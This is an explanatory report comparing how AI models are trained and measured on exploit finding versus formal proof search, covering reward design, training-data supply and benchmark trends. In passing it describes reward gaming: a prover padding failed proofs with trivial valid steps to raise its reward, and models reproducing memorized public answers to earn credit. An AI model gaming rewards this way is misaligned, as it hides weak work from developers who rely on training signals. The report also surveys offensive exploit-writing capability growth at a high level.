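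When every proof in a group fails, the usual advantage is zero, but the step rewards still differ, so training discourages faulty steps (−0.1) slightly more than valid ones (−0.05). These adjustments are small compared with the +3.87 that a lone success among 16 rollouts gets. Step rewards provide a signal in almost every group, but they mainly teach the model to avoid errors.

A valid step may do nothing to finish the proof. A model trying to show that a buffer never overflows could prove that 0 = 0, and Lean would accept the step. If valid steps in failed proofs earned positive rewards, the model could increase its reward by adding pointless ones. Kim and Yun give valid steps in failed proofs small negative rewards, so padding a failed proof lowers its total reward.

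The gains were modest. Kim and Yun trained two seven-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 examples and tested them on MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics. With 64 attempts per problem, the results were:

| Prover and test | Before this training | Reward for complete proofs only | Reward for complete proofs and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
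| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated tests. Step rewards also worked poorly as a replacement for rewarding complete proofs. When Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean on step rewards alone, it scored 56.8% on MiniF2F, almost the same as before training.

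Both provers could already solve more than half of MiniF2F, so these results may understate how much step rewards help when complete proofs are very rare. But step rewards could also help less in that case, because a model can write many valid steps without getting closer to a proof if the theorem depends on an unusual idea.

### Subgoals as separate tasks

Another approach is to divide a theorem into smaller statements and train the model on those. DeepSeek did this in 2025 to prepare training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A large general-purpose model sketched a proof as a series of intermediate statements, or subgoals, and a smaller prover tried to prove each one. When the prover had proved them all, DeepSeek combined the results into a complete proof and used it as a training example.

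Training on each subgoal of a theorem separately can make rewards much more common. Suppose a theorem has four subgoals and the model proves each with probability 20%, independently of the others. If it has to prove all four in the same rollout, it succeeds 0.16% of the time, and only 2.5% of groups of 16 rollouts contain both successes and failures. If each subgoal is a separate training task, 97% of groups do.

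Lean can also help check the sketch. The model marks each unproved subgoal with the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean confirms that the theorem follows from the subgoals. A model therefore can't get a sketch accepted by dividing the theorem into easy but irrelevant statements. It can still propose a subgoal that is false or as hard as the original theorem.

Making each subgoal a separate task also avoids the problem with rewarding individual steps. The model gets no reward until it has proved a whole subgoal, and each proved subgoal is a usable part of the sketched proof. If the sketch can't be completed, those proofs may never contribute to the theorem, but they are still valid and the model may learn general skills from them.

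As with search, the method depends on someone finding a good way to divide the proof, which is hardest when several obligations need the same missing invariant.

### Error messages and open goals

A checker's feedback can also help a model improve its next attempt, even if it doesn't affect the reward. For example, the program that collects messages in a 16-byte buffer keeps *used* + *room* equal to 16. For a message of n bytes, the model has to prove that the total stays at 16 and that *room* doesn't fall below zero.

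The model first splits the statement into two goals and proves the one about the total with simple arithmetic. Lean then shows the remaining goal, *room* − n ≥ 0, and the facts available to prove it. If the only facts are *used* + *room* = 16 and *room* ≥ 0, nothing limits the size of n, so the model can infer that it needs the program's length check, which guarantees n ≤ *room*. If the model uses a tactic incorrectly, Lean reports which one failed and why.

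When an attempt to crash a program fails, the model often learns only that the program ran normally. It can learn more with a debugger, but it has to decide what to look for. Remembering what failed still helps. In Du and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 solved 77% of tasks with 753 attempts when it learned from earlier ones, and 63% with 1,600 attempts when they were independent. The independent attempts often repeated the same idea.

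Feedback of this kind can raise the success rate, which makes mixed groups more common and training more productive. The model also has to learn to use the feedback. Tan's Dafny model saw error messages between attempts but rarely repaired a failed proof.

### Which side has the denser signal

The various kinds of partial credit differ in how much preparation they need and how they can mislead:

| Partial credit | Preparation needed | How it can mislead |
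|---|---|---|
| An input reaches the faulty code | Someone must know where the flaw is | The input may be far from triggering the flaw |
| An input causes the wrong crash | A sanitizer and a record of the right crash | Training may favour a different bug |
| An exploit gains control over part of memory | Special checks for each target program | The model may be unable to turn that control into a full exploit |
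| A proof step is valid | None beyond the proof assistant | The step may be useless |
| A subgoal has a complete proof | A suitable division of the theorem | Another subgoal may be false or too hard |

Partial credit is not very important for exploit finding or proof search when a model solves a task between about 5% and 95% of the time, because more than half of groups of 16 attempts already contain both successes and failures. Some crash tasks are now too easy. Xiaomi's models score roughly 95% on CyberGym, so the next improvement may leave most groups with no failures.

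When the success rate is below about 1%, fewer than one group of attempts in six contains both successes and failures, and partial credit can decide whether training makes any progress. At these rates, proof search usually has the denser reward signal. Lean can check the steps of a failed proof of any theorem, and each completed subgoal can earn a full reward. In exploit finding, an input that doesn't crash the program provides much less information unless someone has built extra checks.

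The advantage can switch to exploit finding when a proof depends on one difficult idea, such as an unusual invariant, because the model can write dozens of valid steps that don't help it find that idea. In a staged exploit, the model normally needs control inside the sandbox to escape it, so a reward for gaining that control is more likely to reflect real progress. This comparison is based on how the rewards work, since no study cited here trained the same model with both kinds of partial credit.

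Which task has the better reward signal therefore depends on how the work divides into steps as well as on its difficulty. A large memory-safety proof can provide frequent rewards if it divides into hundreds of manageable obligations, while a much shorter proof may provide almost none. Exploit training gives useful partial credit on hard targets only where someone has designed stages to reward. Lee and Brumley's check for running code, for example, relies on a feature of V8 and would need a replacement for another browser engine.

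Developers have to do that work for each target program, not for each flaw. Once the checks for V8 existed, OpenAI could build a similar test from 20 newer flaws. Developers could therefore cover many valuable exploits by designing stages for a few widely used browsers and operating systems.

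## The supply of training problems

Training goes through problems quickly. Xiaomi's runs included about 63 crash tasks per step, if the mix of tasks stayed the same throughout. At that rate, the roughly 1,000 crash tasks Xiaomi released publicly would last about 16 steps before any repeated. Developers can reuse tasks, but Xiaomi's training program discards any group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail. The useful problems are therefore those the model solves in some attempts but not others, and their number changes as the model improves.

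### Counting the problems

According to Xiaomi, OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, more than any other source of security tasks. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2024) counted only 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records and found errors in 1,518 of them, such as the wrong crash or the wrong fix. They rebuilt 6,138 flaws from 311 projects, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. CyberGym, which draws on their collection, has 1,507 flaws.

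Commercial suppliers advertise far more. Brumley reports supplying some partner companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month, and Bugcrowd (2026) offers "hundreds of thousands" in a press release. Both figures come from the seller. The product covers finding, exploiting and fixing bugs, so one flaw may account for several environments, but Bugcrowd doesn't explain in the press release how it counts them.

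For proof search, Tan says that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains hundreds of thousands of theorems, and that the amount of verified code is orders of magnitude smaller. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) predicts that the world's verified Verus code will probably stay below a million lines for the next couple of years, which is too little to train a language model.

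Several groups have built collections of software proofs. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*, extracted tasks from eight systems verified in Verus, which were almost all the open-source ones in existence. Stanford's *VeriBench* pairs Python programs with Lean versions. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, cover Dafny, Verus and Lean. (Vericoding means writing a program and its proof from a formal specification.)

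| Collection | Size | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 150 tasks | Prove a small Rust program correct |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | 849 tasks | Prove one function from a real system |
| DafnyBench | 782 tasks | Add the hints that a Dafny program needs |
| Vericoding benchmark | 2,334 Dafny tasks in the set Tan used, plus Verus and Lean tasks | Write a verified program from its specification |
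| VeriBench | 884 tasks | Translate a Python program into Lean, then state and prove its properties |

These figures add up to about 5,000 tasks, counting any overlaps twice, not far below the 6,138 flaws that Mei and colleagues rebuilt. But those flaws all come from real software, often very large, while most of the proof tasks are short exercises. The proof collections are also mainly tests, and a developer who trains on a test can no longer use it to measure progress.

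### Rebuilding old bugs

To turn a recorded bug into a training task, someone has to compile the version of the software that contained the bug. This often fails, for example because the build script depends on a library that has since changed or disappeared. Shi and colleagues found that many old bugs came with operating systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, on which today's agents don't run without extra work.

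Mei and colleagues found that 63% of the old software versions in their comparison failed to build with earlier tools. They identified the common causes and repaired them automatically, which raised the share of flaws they could reproduce from about 37% to 81%. The remaining manual work is a few hours of maintenance each season. An earlier team that reproduced published flaws by hand spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 of them, about ten hours each.

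Coding agents can now do much of this work for other kinds of software. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), an agent receives a bug report, the input that triggered the bug and the expected error, and works out how to build the old version. The task enters the benchmark only if it passes two automatic checks. *CVE-Factory* (2026) automatically reproduced more than 1,000 published flaws, many from a set of 770 that had descriptions but no runnable software. Training on successful runs raised one open model's score on a test of such flaws from 5.3% to 35.8%. Although the largest training set covered only Python, JavaScript and Go, the model also solved six tasks in C, compared with none before training.

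Rebuilding known bugs doesn't create new ones, however. *CyberFactory* (2026), which converts public records into tasks for triggering and patching flaws, says the available records limit its evaluation. OSS-Fuzz found just over 10,000 vulnerabilities in its first nine years, to August 2025, or about 1,100 a year. Crash counts overstate the supply because one bug can cause several crashes.

Brumley's pipeline searches open-source software for new bugs instead of waiting for public reports. It has to remove duplicates too, and each additional bug tends to take more fuzzing to find than the last.

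### Planting new bugs

A developer who can't find enough bugs can make them. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *CyberForge*, did this in C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz:

1. They selected 100 projects that passed all their own tests five times in a row.
2. A program or a model chose a place for the bug, for example a function that an existing fuzz test reaches.
3. A model edited the code there, usually by weakening a safety check. Changing a limit of 16 to 17 in the message-reading function would be a typical edit.
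4. The altered project had to compile and pass its tests, so that ordinary use wouldn't reveal the flaw.
5. The model wrote an input to trigger the flaw. The bug counted only if this input triggered it in the altered version and had no such effect on the original.

Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 passed, or about one in 16. In one experiment, a model working in a single pass produced edits that compiled and passed the tests 68.2% of the time, but none came with a working input. Letting the model retry and trace how outside data reaches the flaw raised the final yield to 7.5%. Even so, the project produced almost as many bugs as OSS-Fuzz finds in a year, and more computing power would produce more.

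Planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones. All but nine of the 1,034 planted bugs changed a single file. Lbath and colleagues compared how widely their edits and real patches spread across functions, and found that the two differed less than two collections of real patches differed from each other. But this is weak evidence of how hard the bugs are to find. A model that remembers the original project might also notice the altered line.

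Training on planted bugs appears to help models repair real ones, contrary to Bugcrowd's claim that models trained on synthetic data often struggle with real flaws. Bugcrowd has an obvious interest in making that claim. Lbath and colleagues trained models to imitate successful repairs of planted bugs, then tested them on 150 real flaws. A model with 31 billion parameters improved from 58.0% to 72.7%. A 12-billion-parameter model scored 8.7% before training, 3.6% after training on 220 successful runs, 12.1% on 440 and 16.0% on 880. The smallest training set therefore lowered its score, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit for exploitation with these bugs.

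Developers can also generate whole practice systems, as Normann and colleagues did for privilege escalation. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* describes a program that packaged 658 hacking-competition puzzles for training. Such puzzles are plentiful and easy to grade, but Lbath and colleagues consider them poor preparation for real software.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

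Textbooks and competitions contain a vast number of mathematical problems in ordinary language, but developers need formal versions to train a prover on them. A language model can translate each problem, often several times, and Lean rejects any version that isn't well formed. Other checks then remove bad translations before the prover attempts the problems.

Suppose the original problem is "show that the difference of two odd numbers is even". A model could produce any of these:

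| Formal statement | Fault |
|---|---|
| For all integers a and b, a − b is even | False, because the translation left out "odd" |
| For every integer a that is both odd and even, and every odd b, a − b is even | Trivial, because no such a exists |
| For all odd integers a and b, a + b is even | True, but not the original problem |

Lean accepts all three as meaningful statements. A prover can expose the first by proving its negation, with a = 1 and b = 0 as the counterexample, and the second by proving that its conditions contradict each other. Neither method catches the third. A second model can compare the formal statement with the original, but it may miss the same mistake.

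An unfaithful translation does little harm in training. A proof that a + b is even is still correct even if that wasn't the original problem, and finding it is still practice. Google DeepMind could therefore train AlphaProof on millions of automatically translated problems, so Mathlib's size no longer limits the supply of mathematical statements. A defender who wants to know whether a particular program is safe needs a faithful translation, because a proof of a different statement may not show that the program is safe.

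### Deriving specifications from code

Software has no equivalent stock of textbook theorems, but it has a great deal of code. Programs can turn some of that code into specifications, as lf-lean's generator did with Rocq code and Anthropic's project did with fuzz tests. Specifying other properties takes more judgement.

For Stanford's VeriBench, a model drafted a Lean version of each Python program, with tests, preconditions and theorems. A person then reviewed each draft against written criteria, and Lean checked the result. The most common faults were duplicate theorems, which had the same content under different names, and vacuous theorems, which hold for any implementation. Reviewers required at least three different kinds of property per task, and they sent back more drafts for breaking this rule than any other. The final tasks may still be incomplete, because VeriBench describes its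 reference theorems as fully proved but also reports a "remaining" rate of unfinished proofs of about 0.57.

The benchmark includes 227 pairs of safe and unsafe functions based on a university security course. In one pair, both functions copy data into a buffer, but only the safe one checks the length first. A useful safety theorem must hold for the safe function and fail for the unsafe one, so checking it against both is a simple way to detect vacuous theorems. The vulnerable and repaired versions of OSS-Fuzz bugs could serve the same purpose, since a specification that both versions satisfy doesn't cover the flaw.

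The *ATLAS* (2025) pipeline starts with programming problems that have a known solution and test cases, writes a Dafny specification for each, and checks the specification with the tests instead of human reviewers. For the message-reading function, a test might require a three-byte message to leave those three bytes in the buffer. The specification is too weak if it also allows an empty buffer, and wrong if it forbids the correct result.

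The pipeline produced 2,700 verified programs. It split each into smaller exercises, such as repairing a broken version or filling in a missing proof, which yielded 19,000 training examples. Examples from the same program are closely related, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Still, training on it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on DafnyBench from 32.4% to 56.9%. The synthetic Verus data in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* tripled a model's success rate compared with earlier synthetic sets.

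### Retraining on successful attempts

Once a model proves a statement, the proof becomes a training example. Tan describes how provers such as Goedel-Prover build on this:

1. The developers train a model on existing proofs. For Goedel-Prover, these included every proof in Mathlib.
2. The model attempts a large set of statements that have no known formal proof.
3. Lean discards the invalid attempts.
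4. The developers add the valid proofs to the training data, train the model again and return to the unsolved statements.

Each round of training can bring harder statements within reach, but only if the model sometimes proves them. If a model proves a statement once in 1,000 tries on average, 100 independent attempts give it about a 10% chance of finding a proof. If it succeeds once in a million tries, that chance is only 0.01%. Without new statements of intermediate difficulty, most new proofs will be of problems the model had nearly mastered.

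Developers can do the same with security tasks. Lbath and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B on 880 of its own successful repairs, which raised its score from 58.0% to 64.7%. Imitating a stronger model produced a larger gain, to 72.7%.

### Using mathematical training on software

A model trained on Mathlib learns Lean's language and tactics and a lot about arithmetic, sets and induction, all of which is useful for software. But programs have complications that are rare in mathematics. For example, n + 1 is greater than n for every whole number, but a one-byte counter goes from 255 back to 0.

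Bursuc and colleagues list such overflows among the probable reasons that models verify fewer programs in Verus than in Dafny. They attribute the even lower success rate in Lean mostly to training on mathematics instead of code verification. If they are right, much of the mathematical training did not carry over. But Dafny also automates more of the work, and in the Lean tests the model saw the state of the proof only five times per task. The comparison can't show how much each factor mattered.

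Software proofs also involve much more material. The average task in VeruSAGE-Bench has 947 lines, compared with 32 in VerusBench, and 496 of those lines are specification, compared with 8. It relies on 2.4 supporting lemmas, compared with 0.07. The model has to find the few relevant definitions among hundreds and work through many cases. If 12 operations must each preserve an invariant in five kinds of state, the proof has 60 cases.

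Success on small programs didn't carry over to real systems at first. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues note that an agent using GPT-4o proved 90% of VerusBench, while an extended version of the agent with the same model proved at most 20% of the tasks from three larger systems. In their own tests with newer models, the best combination of model and agent proved more than 80% of the system tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet models did better with a general coding agent than with one designed for verification.

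Public Verus code was too scarce to explain this improvement. The newer models' ability probably came from ordinary programming, general reasoning and proofs in other languages. None of these studies trained the same model with and without mathematical proofs, so the contribution of mathematics is unknown. The evidence of transfer is clearer in security, where Lbath and colleagues' models trained only on C and C++ but got better at repairing Go, JavaScript and Python.

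### Problems with public answers

Because OSS-Fuzz's bug reports and patches are public, a model can earn the reward for triggering a crash by reproducing a memorized answer. If it does so in every rollout, the task is useless for training.

Newly discovered and planted bugs have no published answers for a model to memorize, which is one reason Brumley prefers newly discovered ones. This protection ends when someone publishes the bugs, and Lbath and colleagues have already released their data. Brumley says experts still have to read transcripts for signs of memorization.

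*Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, by the verification company Galois, raises the same concern about proofs. It argues that public benchmarks soon start to measure recall and calls for private test sets. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues had something close to a private test set in the 157 tasks they took from Atmosphere, an operating system whose code was not online until November 2025. The success rate on these was 83%, similar to the overall rate. Models also proved 33 Atmosphere tasks that human experts had not finished, so there was no human proof to remember. Memorization probably explains little of the overall result, although Atmosphere could be easier than the other systems.

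Memorization is less of a problem in proof training than in exploit training. A model that recalls lemmas and standard arguments, as skilled proof writers do, can use them in new proofs. But a memorized crashing input usually works only on old versions of one program.

### Can computing power close the gap?

People will probably not write enough verified software to close the gap, but models might. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries came to 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's account. That is at least 180 times the amount of Verus code expected to exist in the next couple of years. Machine-written proofs about compiled code are probably repetitive, so the difference in useful material is smaller than the difference in line counts. Even so, a capable model can produce proofs much faster than human experts have.

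Exploit finding and proof search can also share memory-safety problems, since the same fuzz test can supply both a crash task and a proof task. Many OSS-Fuzz programs are too large to verify whole, so the model would have to work function by function. Even so, the shortage of proof problems about memory safety looks temporary.

Specifications of what a program should do will stay scarce for longer. Models can draft them easily, but Stanford still has a person approve every VeriBench task. Its results support this precaution, since none of the agents it tested covered more than about 16% of the reference theorems. Half of the Dafny tasks that Tan examined also failed the quality filter. Computing power can produce more candidates and remove many of the faulty ones, but it can't determine what the software should do.

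Exploit finding is also short of training problems at the highest level of difficulty. Lee and Brumley used 41 flaws in V8, and OpenAI's later test used 20. Planting bugs in a browser engine could add more, but each would need to be exploitable despite the surrounding defences, and checking that takes a successful exploit or an expert. Models that can write those exploits could do this checking, which would give their developers an advantage in building the next set of problems.

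## Measured rates of improvement

Models have improved quickly at both exploit finding and proof search since 2025, but researchers have measured the two differently. The main series of exploit measurements estimates the length of task a model can complete, while almost every proof result is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solved.

### Time horizons on hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its hacking tasks call for skills such as exploiting websites and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), so they cover more than the search for crashing inputs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute turns the results into time horizons:

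1. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert. For just over a third of the tasks, it timed experts doing them. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates.
2. A model attempts the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the model's success rates, the institute estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.
4. It does this for the most capable models of each period and fits an exponential curve to the results.

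Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resembled the ones in the test.

If the time horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 per year. In February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown by a factor of 5.9 per year. The second estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

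Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend by a wide margin. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview appeared seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump, since Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest hacking model of its time. Six tasks are also too few to establish an 80% time horizon, because a model that fails one in five tasks of that length would still have a 26% chance of solving all six.

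By this point, few of the test's tasks were still hard for the models, and the longest takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. Testing more models of the same strength wouldn't resolve this without longer tasks.

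The institute's cyber ranges are harder. These are simulated company networks in which the model starts with a foothold and must carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks have no active defenders, and two ranges are too few to fit a trend to.

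### How results depend on tokens and prices

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately measured hacking time horizons using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the time horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. That 360-fold increase is about 8.5 doublings in seven years, which fits the firm's estimate of one every 9.8 months. Since 2024, the doubling time has been 5.7 months.

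Lyptus uses a 50% success rate instead of 80%, so its three-hour figure isn't directly comparable to Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. The doubling times are easier to compare, and 5.7 months is reasonably close to 4.7 given that the two groups used different tasks.

The time horizon depends heavily on the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. This 3.4-fold increase, or 1.76 doublings, equals about ten months of progress in models at the firm's recent rate.

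If testers raise the token limit with each new model, some of the improvement they measure comes from the extra tokens. A fixed limit avoids this but can understate progress, because newer models make better use of long runs. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, 40 times its limit for the shorter tasks, and expects results would improve further with a higher limit.

Progress also includes lower prices, which time horizons don't measure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the shorter hacking tasks but didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5 on the longer attack. On the tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45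 times less. The saving was much smaller for another pair, with Opus 4.6 at $15.17 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 at $6.12. These figures use advertised prices, which may differ from the actual cost of computing.

AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### CyberGym and the tests that replaced it

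CyberGym measures a narrower skill, triggering known flaws. The best models succeeded on about 20% of its tasks in mid-2025. On Wang and colleagues' full set of 1,507 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% in November 2025, Opus 4.6 scored 67% in February 2026 and Mythos Preview scored 83% in April.

The website Tech Jacks Solutions warns against putting all published CyberGym scores on one chart, because the benchmark's original paper used a subset of 300 tasks. If those 300 were a random sample, though, chance would usually shift a score of 20% by only two or three percentage points. Differences in the software around the model probably matter more, but they are unlikely to explain most of a rise from 20% to 83%.

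The share of tasks that the best model failed fell from 80% to 49%, then 33%, then 17%. Percentage points understate improvement near the top of a test. The last two steps each added 16 percentage points to the score, but the first of them eliminated about a third of the remaining failures and the second eliminated about half.

Anthropic has now dropped CyberGym because the scores are too high to be informative. Its September 2026 system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.1 instead uses tests that go beyond triggering known flaws:

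| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused a memory-safety crash in an open-source program, with no clues about the flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Redirected the program's execution in the same test | 4 runs | 13 runs | 17 runs |
| Wrote a full exploit for the JavaScript engine of an older Firefox version | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The three models are almost equal at finding bugs but differ widely at exploiting them. The similar scores in the first row may mean that bug finding has stopped improving, or that something other than skill prevents the models from succeeding on about a fifth of the targets. The 98% score on the Firefox test also leaves little room to measure further improvement. That test leaves out the browser's process sandbox, so the score doesn't mean that the model could take over a normal Firefox installation that often. On ExploitBench, with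 the V8 engine's sandbox switched on, Mythos 5.1 executed its own code in 222 of 410 runs.

According to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026), Epoch AI found in June 2026 that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, but could not tell how much better the model was at discovering flaws. Reports of new flaws had surged under Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to the model, but spending on the search had surged too.

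A single rate for "exploit finding" therefore combines two skills with different evidence of progress. In 2026, models clearly improved at turning flaws into exploits, but the evidence on whether they got better at finding flaws is mixed.

### Proof tests repeated with newer models

The 2025 vericoding results mentioned at the outset (82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean) count a task as solved if any tested model solved it. They are a poor baseline for later models because testing more models can only raise the total. Tan also gives the best single-model scores, which were 67.5% for Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9% for Verus (GPT-5) and 17.9% for Lean (GPT-5).

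The Lean score has probably risen a great deal since then. Part of the benchmark comes from VERINA, a set of small tasks in which a model writes a program and proves that it meets a given specification. In 2025, the best single model solved 15.3% of 189 VERINA tasks. In Tan's 2026 experiments, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 62.6% of 187, using direct attempts followed by up to five rounds of repair. The 2025 models also had a fixed number of repair rounds. The success rate quadrupled between models released about six months apart, though the prompts and surrounding software may have differed.

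Scores rose earlier on DafnyBench, where the model restores missing hints so that a Dafny program verifies. The best score was about 68% in the original study and about 89% when researchers repeated the test in 2025 with the same prompts and criteria. Together, the models in the repeat solved 96% of the programs, so scores have little room left to rise.

For proofs about larger systems, the best record comes from VeruSAGE-Bench, on which Yang and colleagues ran four models from 2025. Each score below is for the agent software that suited the model best:

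| Model | Released | All 849 tasks | Hardest project |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 41% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 55% | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | 37% |

The two Sonnet models used the same general-purpose coding agent, so they give the fairest comparison. In four months, the failure rate fell from 36% to 19%. Progress was much slower on the hardest project, a controller for Kubernetes, which is a system that manages software running on many servers. The project's average task has 4,016 lines, including 2,037 lines of specification. When Sonnet 4.5 failed on these tasks, the human proof often used an invariant stronger than the property being proved.

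Sonnet 4.5 often failed on another project, an operating-system component, because the developers had hidden some definitions and supplied lemmas about them instead. The model tended to treat the definitions as necessary, although the lemmas were enough.

### Complete success on Iris, partial success on repositories

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues reported that their system, Aria, had proved all 4,257 lemmas they gave it from the core of Iris. Iris is a framework in Rocq for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, and proving one of its lemmas can take an expert hours or days. Aria used Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary coding agent. It took about 380 hours of model time in total, averaging just over five minutes per lemma, and the longest proof took 4.7 hours.

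Earlier learning-based systems for Rocq had proved between 12% and 48% of their test theorems. They were tested on different benchmarks from Aria, so the difference between 48% and Aria's 100% isn't a measured rate of improvement. Reglang, a library of 318 theorems about patterns in text, allows a better comparison. Earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight of these theorems, and Aria proved all of them.

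Memorization probably doesn't explain most of Aria's success. Kan and colleagues removed the original proofs and cut off network access, and Aria's proofs differed from the published ones except in trivial one-line cases. Aria also proved 72 lemmas in Lean that had no previous Lean proof.

A month later, Vero reported weaker results. Ye and colleagues gave agents 90 minutes to write and verify each of 43 software repositories in Lean. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27. Every configuration failed on the same ten repositories, even when the agents received working code and only had to prove it correct.

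Tan's results were lower still on Dalek-Bench, a set of 190 tasks from a project to verify a widely used cryptography library. On a sample of 30, GPT-5.3 Codex solved three with direct attempts and repairs, and five when it could also use Lean's search and diagnostic tools. Tan's more elaborate system, which divides proofs into smaller parts, solved two, although it had beaten direct repair on the pilot tasks.

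These results fit together once one looks at what each test provides and what it counts as a success:

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as one success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aria on Iris | A lemma, with the definitions and earlier lemmas around it | That lemma is proved, with up to 30 retries | 4,257 of 4,257 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | A function, its specification and the statements of useful lemmas | The function is verified | 81% of 849 |
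| VERINA | A specification for a small program | The program is written and verified | 117 of 187 |
| Vero | Specifications for a whole repository | Every specification is proved | 27 of 43 |
| Dalek-Bench | A theorem and the statements of its supporting lemmas, typically ten | The theorem and all its supporting lemmas are proved | 2 to 5 of 30 |

The score drops sharply when one success requires many proofs. A Dalek-Bench task with ten supporting lemmas has 11 statements to prove. If a model proved each with probability 81%, independently of the others, it would complete only 10% of such tasks. A score of three out of 30 is therefore compatible with a fairly high success rate on individual statements.

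In Vero, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications. A repository has 63 specifications on average, so if each had the same independent chance of being proved, GPT-5.5 would complete an average repository about once in 5,000 attempts. It completed 27 repositories because its failures were concentrated. The roughly 340 unproved specifications were in only 16 repositories, nine of which had more than ten each.

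The tests also differ in how much of the planning people have already done. Aria worked from lemmas that experts chose, while Vero's agents had to invent their own. To see how much this mattered, Ye and colleagues counted the layers of supporting lemmas that each specification needed in one agent's successful proofs. When the other agents had to write the code as well as the proofs, they proved 84% of the specifications that needed no supporting lemmas and 51% of those that needed four or more layers.

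The time limits were also very different. The hardest Iris lemma took about three times as long as Vero allows for an entire repository. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight repositories in Vero and was often still writing proofs when time ran out. An agent with several days might do much better, although the missing invariants suggest extra time wouldn't be enough for every repository.

Together, the results suggest that models are now very good at proving a well-chosen statement but much less reliable at choosing the statements for a large project. Research mathematics fits this pattern. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, wrote Lean proofs of long-standing open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Tan. Such proofs can be very hard, but someone has already written down what to prove.

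### Verified software on a time-horizon graph

Theorem Labs tried to put verified software on the scale that researchers use for other AI tasks. It started with a graph by METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for ordinary software engineering, where nobody proves the code correct. It then added points for four verification benchmarks: AlphaVerus, FVAPPS, VERINA and its own lf-lean. For each benchmark, it measured how long people needed to write the code for the hardest problems that AI had solved.

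Theorem Labs then drew two curves. For the lower one, it assumed that verified software improves at the rate METR found for ordinary software, and used the three older benchmarks only to set the curve's height. The upper one is an exponential fitted to all four benchmarks. It rises faster than METR's curve, and Theorem Labs concludes that verified software engineering appears to be catching up with unverified software engineering.

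That conclusion depends heavily on lf-lean, the only benchmark in the upper curve that isn't also in the lower one. The growth rate is estimated from only four points, which come from different tests run with different models and methods.

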